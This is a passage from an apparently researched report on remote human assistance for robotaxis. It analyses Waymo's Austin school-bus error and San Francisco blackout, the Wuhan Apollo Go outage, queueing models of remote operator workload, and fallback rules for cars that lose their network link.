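The ranges cover the three levels of distraction. Participants took about seven seconds longer to solve a problem with the harder digit task than with the easier one. They were not reliably slower with the harder task than with no digit task, but practice may have hidden some of the effect, because everyone did the undistracted problems first. Participants also rated their own situation awareness as high enough to do the job.

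People in the experiment took about 35 to 60 seconds on average to join a scene and deal with it, depending on the problem. The experiment doesn't show how often people get it wrong, because clearing the shuttle was the right response every time the puddle appeared, and the interface suggested it. Someone who pressed the button without looking would have been recorded as fast and correct. A test closer to the Austin case would mix harmless puddles with real hazards and count how often people cleared the shuttle to drive into a hazard.

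In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) studied heavier workloads by having 23 participants guide one to four simulated cars through motorway roadworks, with two minutes to resolve all the requests. The participants used three methods: drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for the car to follow, and choosing one of several paths the system offered. They could handle several cars at once, but they performed worse when they did, and pilot tests had already shown that four requests were very demanding. The simulation left out network delays, so real conditions would probably be harder.

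Participants preferred choosing from suggested paths, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw a path themselves. Offering choices therefore seems to help busy agents, but it also makes a bad suggestion easier to approve. The simulated cars avoided collisions but didn't check whether a chosen path led out of the roadworks, so only the participant could rule out a path that didn't.

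### What the question invites

"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. An agent might answer "no" because the vehicle isn't a school bus, because the bus has its signals off, or because the agent can't see any signals in the picture. Only the first two are reasons to drive on. It would be safer to ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether a stop arm is out, and whether red lights are flashing. The agent could answer "can't tell" to any of these, and the car would treat that answer as a reason to wait.

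Automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests without checking it properly, doesn't easily explain the Austin mistake. If the question suggested any answer, it was "yes", and the agent said "no". Automation bias would be a greater danger if the car asked whether it could proceed, or if the screen highlighted a button for clearing the car to proceed, as in Schrank and colleagues' experiment.

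Habit may be a better explanation. If cars often send agents questions about parked buses and vans that only look like school buses, the right answer is usually "no", and an agent may come to expect it. People who search X-ray images for rare objects, as airport screeners do, tend to miss a larger share of them the rarer they are. Waymo hasn't published how often the right answer to this question is "yes", so this explanation is a guess.

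More context could help with both habit and poor wording. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a touchscreen for remote agents and tested it with 14 experienced operators. They note that operators usually join without knowing what led up to the situation, so their screen includes a bar showing road signs from earlier stretches and warnings about what lies ahead. In Austin, a line on the screen might have told the agent that the car had stopped because it detected flashing red lights. This would also have made the agent more inclined to agree with the car, which would have helped in Austin but would be less helpful when a car mistakes a parked van for a bus.

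### A second opinion, a fixed rule or a wider berth

Waymo retrains agents who make mistakes. Retraining an agent helps if that agent was careless or poorly prepared, but it does little if most agents would have given the same answer to the same question and picture.

A company could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. In the example where the car is 90 per cent sure and each agent misses active signals 2 per cent of the time, two independent answers of "no" reduce the chance that the signals are active to about 0.4 per cent. If half of the agents' mistakes come from pictures that would mislead anyone, the chance is still about 9 per cent, compared with 16 per cent after one "no". The second agent should therefore answer without knowing what the first one said, and preferably look at a different view or an earlier part of the video. This takes twice as much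 staff time, and the car has to wait for the slower answer. That may be acceptable for school buses, but it would be wasteful for questions about whether the cabin is clean.

Another remedy is a rule that keeps the car stopped, whatever the agent says, while its own software detects flashing red lights or an extended stop arm on a school bus. In the example of 1,000 stops, this rule prevents all 18 illegal passes that occur when the car obeys the agent, but it also makes the car wait needlessly in 98 cases where the agent would rightly have released it. Most of these waits would be short, but a parked bus with a broken stop arm could block the car for hours. The rule would therefore need an exception that a senior agent or a worker at the scene could authorise after a closer look.

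Such a rule has to rely on what the sensors detected before the agent answered and what they continue to detect afterwards. If the agent's "no" can change the software's conclusion about the signals, the rule no longer applies when it is most needed. The rule also does nothing when the car fails to recognise the bus.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that they obeyed the law. Waymo refused because it believed that its software updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, either putting safety drivers in the cars or routing the cars around buses whose positions appear in online tracking apps. Safety drivers are expensive, and routing depends on accurate live positions for every bus. A pause would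 have meant fewer morning and afternoon trips for Waymo, but it would have reduced the danger whether the next mistake came from the software or from an agent.

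## The San Francisco blackout, when too many cars asked at once

About three weeks before the car in Austin got a wrong answer, many Waymo cars in San Francisco waited too long for any answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described its cars' behaviour that day in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services in the state.

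### From noon to 11 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the area without power at some point. The first traffic lights failed at about noon. Waymo's cars treated them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and sometimes checked with an agent first. According to Waymo, this worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. The company began calling some cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power.

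At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking its cars or bringing them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo hasn't explained why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. Darkness may have lowered the cars' confidence, since the sun set at about 4:55 p.m. that day and a junction with no working lights is harder to make out at night. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors in March that the scale of the blackout in the evening had combined with the system's caution at fully dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. His account is consistent with darkness playing a part but doesn't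 confirm it.

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It blamed the delays on a "concentrated spike" in requests. A rough calculation supports the emphasis on timing. If every crossing had needed 30 seconds of an agent's attention, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, enough to keep five or six agents busy if spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m.

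### What the 1,593 stops include

California defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo's cars logged 1,593 of these in the blackout area, or about 1.9 per car. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and workers had to fetch the rest. Waymo had at first refused to give the number. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative said only, at a hearing on 9 January, that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

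Waymo points out that the total includes not only stops at dark signals but also cars held up by congestion, other people's erratic driving or a stationary vehicle in front. It adds that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it got unless an expert reviews that stop. Both caveats are fair, but the stationary vehicle in front was sometimes another Waymo, so one unanswered request for help could cause several stops.

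The 96 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a car that drove on after half an hour counts the same as one that drove on after two minutes. Waymo hasn't published how long the stops lasted or how many such stops its cars make on an ordinary Saturday.

The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency calculated from Waymo's percentage that workers may have had to retrieve as many as 64 cars. Waymo notes that its retrievals include cars already parked out of the way of traffic. A later summary by SFCTA, the city's transportation planning agency, gave the number of retrievals as at least 63. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

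SFMTA also found 42 incidents involving driverless cars in city records for 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. A stalled car also held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The records undercount the incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Suspending service stops new trips but doesn't immediately clear cars from the streets. Cars returning to a depot may still have to cross dark junctions, and Waymo let passengers finish trips they had begun.

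### How the queue forms

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how a fleet can go from coping with a blackout to standing still. Suppose all 829 cars are in the blackout area at once, 70 agents serve only this city, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Each car drives for two minutes, reaches a dark traffic light, sends a request, and waits there for an answer.

Seventy agents can give 140 answers a minute between them. With 829 cars taking turns, each car gets an answer every 829/140, or about 5.9, minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving and half a minute being helped, which leaves about 3.4 minutes of waiting for an agent to become free. In general, with N cars, c agents, s minutes per answer and d minutes of driving between questions, the average wait is

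N × s / c − d − s

whenever this is greater than zero. At any moment in the example, about 280 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 479 are waiting.

If each car instead requests help once an hour, the fleet sends about 14 requests a minute, enough to keep about seven agents busy. A company would want a few more because requests arrive in bunches, but with ten agents the average wait would be around two seconds.

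| Driving time between questions | Agents busy | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7 | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 39 | Almost none |
| 4 minutes | 70 | 1.4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 70 | 3.4 minutes |
| 1 minute | 70 | 4.4 minutes |

The agents keep up until cars request help more often than about once every 5.4 minutes of driving. Beyond that rate, a lasting queue forms. The number of cars is fixed and a waiting car can't send a second request, so the queue stops growing once enough cars are stopped that the rest send requests no faster than the agents can answer them.

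The example is more extreme than the real evening. It would produce 140 stoppage events a minute, passing Waymo's total for the whole day in less than 12 minutes. The real cars must have sent requests less often, or fewer of them were in the area at once. But Waymo's agents also served other cities. If only 35 of them were free for San Francisco, the wait in the example would rise from 3.4 minutes to 9.3.

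Two features of the real system probably made matters worse. In ordinary driving, Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent replies, which shortens the queue. At dark signals, according to the filing, the cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request, so the queue doesn't shrink this way just when requests are most frequent. Stationary cars also cause congestion, which prompts more requests from other cars and may give agents more complicated scenes to judge.

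In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor management of the request queue may also have contributed to the delays. Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, has seen poor systems for sorting, queueing and reassigning requests elsewhere in the industry. When demand exceeds capacity, a badly managed queue can cause far longer delays than the shortage of people would by itself. For example, an agent might open a request from a car that is blocked by another car whose own request is further down the queue. Smith offers this as speculation, and Waymo hasn't described how it ordered requests that night.

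Where the cars waited mattered as much as how long they waited. A car that pulls over before joining the queue for remote help does little harm. Smith argues that if a car pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, its system is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it hasn't reached a proper minimal risk condition. For four years, Smith has pushed for J3016 to set a minimum standard for that condition.

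### Why the staffing ratio is a poor guide

Waymo's figures for February 2026 work out at about 43 cars per agent, which can be more than enough staff on an ordinary day. If 3,000 cars each request help once an hour at unrelated times, and each answer takes 30 seconds, about 25 agents are busy on average. Even when requests cluster by chance, they would rarely need more than 40 agents. Spreading a large fleet over many cities helps, because a busy minute in Phoenix usually coincides with a quiet one somewhere else.

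The averaging works only while the requests are independent, and a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at the same time. If 829 of the 3,000 cars start requesting help after every two minutes of driving, answering them without delay takes about 166 agents, and the rest of the fleet still needs 18. The company would then need 184 agents instead of 25, but it would still have the same number of cars per agent as before.

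City supervisors asked Waymo in March for its ratio of agents to cars, but the company's representatives declined to provide it, according to SFCTA. Waymo also wouldn't tell the supervisors when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. A more useful question would have been how many extra certified agents Waymo can have at their screens within ten minutes.

### When a question becomes too expensive

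In the earlier example with a possible $10,000 error, asking was worth up to $40 of delay. Suppose a car stopped at a junction costs the people it holds up a total of $12 a minute. On a quiet day, waiting half a minute for an answer costs $6, so the car should ask. In the blackout example, the car waits 3.9 minutes, which costs about $47, so it should cross without asking.

Asking for help also delays other cars. Each answer occupies one of the 70 agents for 30 seconds, which delays every car in the queue by about 0.4 seconds. With 479 cars waiting, that adds about three and a half minutes of standing time in total, which costs another $41. A car that counts only its own delay will therefore ask too often when the queue is long. Help would still be worth the wait if the mistake in question were a $100,000 crash, because the limit would then be $400.

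Waymo's confirmation checks date from its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars and the checks took up little of its remote staff's time. The company writes that they worked well in smaller outages. It seems not to have revised them as the fleet grew, until the evening of the blackout, when too many cars requested checks at once.

### Earlier alarms and marked regions

By the end of January, Waymo had set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. In December, about 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of service, so there was room for a faster response. But an alert only helps if somebody can act on it quickly. If all the cars in the example began asking at the two-minute rate at the same time, nearly 300 of them would be waiting after two minutes. The company would then have to take 479 cars off the road to clear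 the queue, and some of those would need to cross dark junctions to leave.

Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the lights are dark, so they request help less often. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Jain went further at the March hearing, saying that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This addresses the cause of the queue, because one message from a person replaces hundreds of separate answers to largely the same question.

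Dropping the confirmation requests removes a check at each junction. At the invented error rates from the $10,000 example (0.5 per cent alone and 0.1 per cent with help), 7,000 crossings would produce about 35 mistakes without confirmation and seven with it. Many of these would be trivial, such as taking another driver's turn, but some might not be. Waymo hasn't published how often an agent told a car to wait at a dark light when the car would otherwise have gone. If that almost never happened, the cars lose little by dropping the checks.

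In a blackout, the four-way-stop rule is also wrong at some junctions. Waymo says police had to direct traffic by hand at some of them. A car that no longer requests help with dark lights must still detect an officer in the road and follow the officer's signals, or request help with those. Someone could also draw the marked region too large or leave it in place after the power returns. Every car inside would then get the same misleading information at once, whereas an agent's wrong answer misleads one car.

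It would be safer for cars to send fewer confirmation requests when the queue is long. Agents were answering at their normal pace in the early afternoon of 20 December, so there was no reason to cut back then, but there was a strong reason by 5:30 p.m. A car that received the expected wait time could limit its requests to the junctions where it was least certain, and pull over before sending them.

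### Deciding who gets help first

A company can also rank the requests. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created a triage-type system for operational issues but gives no details. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how software could do the ranking. The system, developed at Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs, is a language model that runs on a central server and scores cars by how urgently they need a person.

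Each car sends a short message listing nearby road markings, the objects it has detected and their likely movements, and the path it plans to take. The message is about 40 kilobytes, 625 times smaller than the camera images it replaces, which helps when many cars share a crowded network. The model returns a description of the scene, an assessment of the plan and an urgency score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger. The description is meant to help an agent who joins a scene midway.

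To train and test the model, the researchers took recorded human driving and replaced some of the drivers' paths with unsuitable ones, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed. Another language model drafted the scores and explanations, and people corrected them. FleetAgent's score counted as a failure if it was lower than the human-checked score or more than two points higher. FleetAgent failed in 12.1 per cent of cases, compared with 15.1 per cent for a general-purpose model given the same information as text.

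One failure in eight would put about 58 of the 479 waiting cars in the wrong place. The measure doesn't distinguish a score one point too low from a real danger rated as harmless, so it is hard to tell how serious those failures would be. The researchers tested the system only on recorded data, without agents or a live fleet. Assessing one car took an average of 4.4 seconds on a single processor. At that rate, assessing 829 cars one after another would take about an hour, so a company would need many processors or would have to assess cars in batches.

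FleetAgent's scale is poorly suited to a blackout. A car waiting at a dark traffic light is safe but inefficient, so it and hundreds of others would each score about 5. The cars differ in how they affect everyone else, but FleetAgent scores only each car's own plan. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, and argues that agents may need to free particular cars first. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described the same problem in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), saying "the rest turn into paperweights" when the first car in a long line can't work out how to proceed.

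Ranking requests doesn't normally let agents answer more of them. In the example, agents give 140 answers a minute whatever the order, so moving one car up the queue makes others wait longer. A line of cars is an exception, because if nine Waymos are stopped only by the one in front, answering the front car frees all ten. A ranking that accounted for cars' positions could therefore clear a street with far fewer answers, and one that also put cars blocking an ambulance first would prevent some of the worst harm.

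### Calls for proof and for backup

Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman thinks a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove to regulators that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and has advised the federal road safety regulator. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

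The queueing example supports a requirement tied to fleet size. With 350 cars, the same 70 agents could answer a question from each car after every two minutes of driving with almost no queue, but with 829 cars they couldn't. A company that grows without either hiring more agents or making its cars ask for help less often may see nothing wrong until its cars all ask at once. SFMTA asked the commission to require emergency plans that scale with the fleet and that the city can test in exercises. In reply to the commission's questions, Waymo said the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

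Backup staff would have helped in December, provided they were certified and could start within minutes. But they would be idle most of the time, so they would be an expensive way to handle a problem that better software could reduce. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on agents in the Philippines during an emergency. When cars are waiting for answers, the number of agents matters more than their location, and an earthquake in California won't cut power to a centre on another continent. Agents can't help cars that have lost their connection, however many are on duty.

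### The fireworks of 4 July

San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge, and KQED reports that more than 30 of them blocked the only parking area for hours. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with the crowds even before the fireworks and had got stuck in travel lanes. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) sees the evening as confirming what officials had learned in December.

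The July 4 gridlock did resemble the blackout, since many cars got stuck in one place for one reason and blocked each other and the buses. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman offered an explanation like the one for the blackout: Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, so if 100 cars get stuck together, there aren't enough people to free them all at once.

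A backlog of requests seems unlikely to have been the main cause. Seventy agents giving 30-second answers could get through 100 requests in about a minute. They would fall behind only if each car needed prolonged help or sent repeated requests. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF, unplanned road closures. It didn't mention a backlog, though it had after the blackout. If a car park's exit is jammed, an agent may answer at once but have nowhere to send the car.

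Many people in the area also reported losing mobile phone service. If the cars lost service too, some of their requests never reached an agent. According to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026), Waymo said several cars then ran out of battery in the traffic and had to wait for a tow. Waymo hasn't released its records of when each car requested help and when it received a reply, which would show whether requests failed to arrive or waited in a long queue.

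The remedies from December would have done little in the Presidio, where there was no blackout to mark and there were no dead traffic lights to trigger an alert. Keeping most of the cars out of the area beforehand would have worked whether the bottleneck was the agents, the network or the road. Lurie asked that companies "prove it before you deploy it" at large events, and some residents wanted Waymo kept away from such events altogether. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith accepted such restrictions in some situations as a short-term measure, but not permanently, because hospital staff and night cleaners still have to travel when the streets are full.

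## The Wuhan outage, when cars stopped in the road

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on roads across Wuhan, in central China, some with passengers inside. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Driverless cars in San Francisco had faced dark traffic lights or holiday crowds, but nothing unusual seems to have happened on the roads in Wuhan. The most likely explanation is that the Wuhan taxis lost contact with Baidu's servers.

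### Two hours on the ring road

Police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars had stopped, according to a traffic officer in a video described in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The officer said the doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Nobody was hurt, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

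One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The app kept showing the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded.

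FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes an account of another passenger, who did get through. The car turned a corner and stopped, and a message on its screen said that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An employee answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The passenger then opened the door and left. The emergency line therefore worked for at least some people, but reaching an employee did not necessarily bring anyone to the car.

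### System failure or lost link

The police said early on 1 April that they suspected a system failure and were still investigating. "System failure" could refer to the software in each car, the company's servers or the connection between them.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from 凤凰网科技, the technology pages of a Chinese news site, gives a more specific explanation but cites no source for it. In its account, the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform (the servers that support the whole fleet), which triggered a safety response that stopped them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet, Jiemian News, that so many simultaneous stops pointed to broken communication more than to a fault in the driving software. That is a reasonable inference, but a faulty software update or map sent to every car could also stop them all at once.

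Lu's experience gives the lost-link explanation some support. His car eventually drove off the carriageway, so it could still steer and brake, and its sensors were presumably working. But the automated message and the SOS calls show that some cars could still communicate. The emergency phone may use a separate connection, or the mobile network may have been working while Baidu's servers were not.

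On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the city would publish its findings. FintecDaily reported no findings in September, and Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed. The lost link remains the best-supported explanation, but nobody has officially confirmed it.

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. A few weeks later, the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits nationwide, which prevented robotaxi companies from adding cars, starting new tests or expanding to other cities, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The suspension had ended by 23 July, when *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that authorisations were again in force.

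Apollo Go's cars returned to some of Wuhan's outlying districts in August, though users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August, the company updated the risk notice in its app. The notice lists network faults and loss of communication among the known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride.

### What a car can do without its link

A car usually detects a lost link by exchanging short "heartbeat" messages with a server. If several in a row fail to arrive, the car treats the link as lost. Suppose the limit is ten seconds without a heartbeat. At 60 km/h, a car takes 18 seconds to drive through a 300-metre tunnel, so if there is no signal inside, every trip through it triggers the lost-link response. A Level 4 car needs the link only when it requests help, so its limit can be much longer than that of a remotely driven car.

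One response is to continue alone. The car's cameras, radar, laser sensors and onboard computers work without the link, but the car needs a stored map of the route and a way to work out its position without the network, usually by matching what the sensors detect against that map. It can't receive news of recent road closures or ask for help, which matters more the further it drives. If a car needs an agent's answer once every 50 miles on average (an invented figure), the chance that it will need one is about 4 per cent over the next two miles and about 33 per cent over the next 20. Driving a short distance to a parking place is therefore much safer than finishing a long trip.

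The car can also leave the traffic lane as soon as possible. To do this it must detect vehicles approaching from behind and beside it, and its map must show shoulders, lay-bys and side streets. Its sensors must then confirm that the space is free, because the map doesn't show parked vehicles. On an elevated road without a shoulder, the car has to continue to the next exit. At 40 km/h, it takes about a minute and a half to reach an exit one kilometre away.

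Stopping immediately is the least demanding fallback, because the car needs working brakes and enough steering to stay in its lane, but doesn't need a map or a view behind it. This makes it a suitable last resort when the main computer or the sensors fail and the car may not be able to do anything else safely. Losing the remote link doesn't damage the computer or the sensors. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost this link, they used a response meant for cars that can't sense their surroundings, even though they could probably still sense theirs.

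The drivers behind are then in danger. A driver at 80 km/h who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 70 metres to stop. If the lorry in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary taxi 50 metres ahead, the driver has to swerve or hit it.

A company may still have reasons to stop a car that has lost its link, since it can't supervise the car or order it to halt if its software turns out to be faulty. Several Chinese cities also require companies to have remote safety officers who supervise the cars, and a car that continues without a link is driving unsupervised. But these are reasons to end the trip soon, which a car can do by driving to the next exit.

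### One car or a hundred

When one car stops in a lane, other drivers go round it. A hundred stopped cars can block the alternative routes too, and may delay the crews sent to move them. Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs 30 minutes to reach and move a car. Clearing a hundred cars would take them five hours, even if traffic never delayed them.

Companies can easily underestimate this danger because it doesn't affect the average. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in its lane on a given evening, an average of one car would stop per evening. Ten or more would stop on the same evening only about once in nine million evenings.

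The cars could instead all depend on one server and never stop individually. If the server fails on one evening in 1,000 and every car stops when it does, the average is still one stop per evening, and each car is as reliable as before. But all 1,000 cars stop in the road on the same evening, and none stop on the other 999. A regulator who looks only at stops per car or per mile can't tell these two fleets apart.

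Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it also weakens backup systems. Suppose a car has two mobile connections from different operators, each of which is down 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both are down together only once in a million. But if both connections depend on the same server, and that server is down 1 time in 10,000, the car is out of contact slightly more than 1 time in 10,000. The second connection therefore makes the link about 11 times more reliable, rather than the 1,000 times it would if the server never failed. A second server helps only if it doesn't share the first one's faults, such as a bad software update.

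The surest protection is to limit the harm from losing the server by having each car drive to the nearest safe parking place. A server failure would still affect all the cars at once, but it would no longer leave them all in traffic lanes. Many cars may head for the same few spaces near an exit, though, and because they all run the same software, an error in the parking manoeuvre would appear throughout the fleet.

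### Eleven cases in *When Stopping Fails*

Tandon and colleagues argue more generally that stopping is a poor response to many situations a car can't handle. They compiled a table of 11 entries from 2022 to 2026, five of them from one California hearing in April 2024. For each entry, they judged whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control, often choosing two, and suggested an improvement. They listed control in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five.

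The table shows the variety of failures better than it explains their causes, because Tandon and colleagues had to infer what went wrong inside each car from how it behaved. Besides harmful stops, the table includes a car that drove away from police officers during a traffic stop and others that went through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines.

The headings also leave out the mobile network and the company's servers. The table attributes the 2023 stoppage in San Francisco's North Beach to control, but Cruise, which ran the cars, said at the time that a music festival had overloaded the mobile network. The suggestion that such cars pull over to a safe area before stopping is sensible whatever the cause. The Wuhan outage would be just as hard to classify.

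Most of the proposals would let people influence what a car does when it is stuck or cannot interpret a situation. For example, cars would recognise hand signals from police officers and road workers. The paper cites a program that correctly identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions and with a standard set of gestures. Smoke or bad weather might make it much less accurate. Tandon and colleagues therefore want the software to estimate the likelihood that it has interpreted a gesture correctly and that the person making it has the authority to direct traffic.

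The paper also proposes that cars follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", after checking that these are feasible, lawful and safe. Live data on roadworks would help the cars plan, and remote assistance or remote driving would help with the remaining cases. The paper calls for a central incident-reporting system because companies and public bodies now keep separate records.

Remote help and live data would have been little use in Wuhan if the cars had lost their network connection. Gestures and spoken instructions don't need a network. If the cars could have followed an officer's instruction to move to the next exit, police could have cleared many of them without waiting for Baidu. Officers would still have had to reach the cars one at a time, and the cars would have needed some protection against people pretending to be police.

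### When pulling over does the harm

A rule that a car must always leave the lane would also be dangerous, as the Cruise crash of October 2023 shows. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) as it tried to pull over.

Tandon and colleagues include the dragging in their table, but in their discussion they blame the harm on the car's sudden stop. Stopping was the right response, and the dragging happened because the car moved again. Engineers who reviewed the crash for Cruise found that the software had mistaken it for a side collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a side collision. Cruise at first failed to disclose the dragging fully, and California suspended its driverless permits later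 that month.

A car that has lost its link should normally move out of traffic, but any car that may have hit a person should stay where it is until somebody has checked underneath. A car's sensors mostly cover the area around it, so a clear path to the kerb doesn't prove that nobody is under the car. Without a link, a remote agent can't check either, so the car has to wait for people at the scene.

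The difficult cases are minor collisions on fast roads. A car that stays in its lane after a light bump puts its passengers at risk of a second, worse crash. If it moves, it relies on its software to judge correctly that the bump was light and involved only another vehicle, and Cruise's software got a similar judgement wrong. A company still faces this choice if it gives its cars one response for every emergency.

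### China's rule for a lost link

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, requires cars to cope with a lost link by themselves. The industry ministry published a draft on 12 February 2026, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). That was nearly seven weeks before the Wuhan outage, so the outage didn't prompt the standard, though it may have influenced later versions. A further draft was open for comment until 24 June, according to LexisNexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026).

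China issued the final standard on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The new standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024.

According to 凤凰网科技's paraphrase of the June draft, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the ADS must carry out a reasonable control strategy using the car's own systems rather than relying on remote assistance. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. News18a's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* reports that Level 4 systems must manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the dynamic driving task. SAE International's definition of Level 4 implies much the same, but it only defines the term. Under the Chinese standard, manufacturers can't sell a new model that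 doesn't comply.

A "reasonable" strategy might still include stopping in the lane. Sun Hang, who helped to draft the standard, interpreted it more strictly in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, reported by 唐 (2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*. He said that a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, while a Level 4 car should aim to reach a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic. A car that stops on an elevated ring road when it can still drive would miss that aim, though a car with failed steering might have to stop there.

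Xiao and Ge (2026) report in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that manufacturers must also give regulators a file describing the system's architecture, its risks and how they have reduced them. Inspectors could test the response to a lost link by disconnecting one car on a track. If that car can park without help, the other cars in its fleet should be able to as well, at least where there is room. The test wouldn't show what happens when a server stays connected but sends every car a faulty map. To cover that, the file would have to include the servers as part of the system.

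The French transport ministry's *Automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2024) comes closer to this view. It counts remote intervention among the functions that help an automated transport system operate safely on a set route or in a set zone. If remote help contributes to safety, a company should have to show what happens when one vehicle loses it and when all of them do.

Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required companies testing or demonstrating driverless cars to send someone to a stuck car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list compiled with the help of language models. The companies must also have one remote safety officer per car or, with special approval, one for every three cars. The 15-minute rule is easy to meet when one car breaks down. But if a hundred stop at once and the company has the ten crews from the earlier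 example, 90 cars will still have nobody on the way after 15 minutes.

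## Tesla and Vay, where a person drives from a distance

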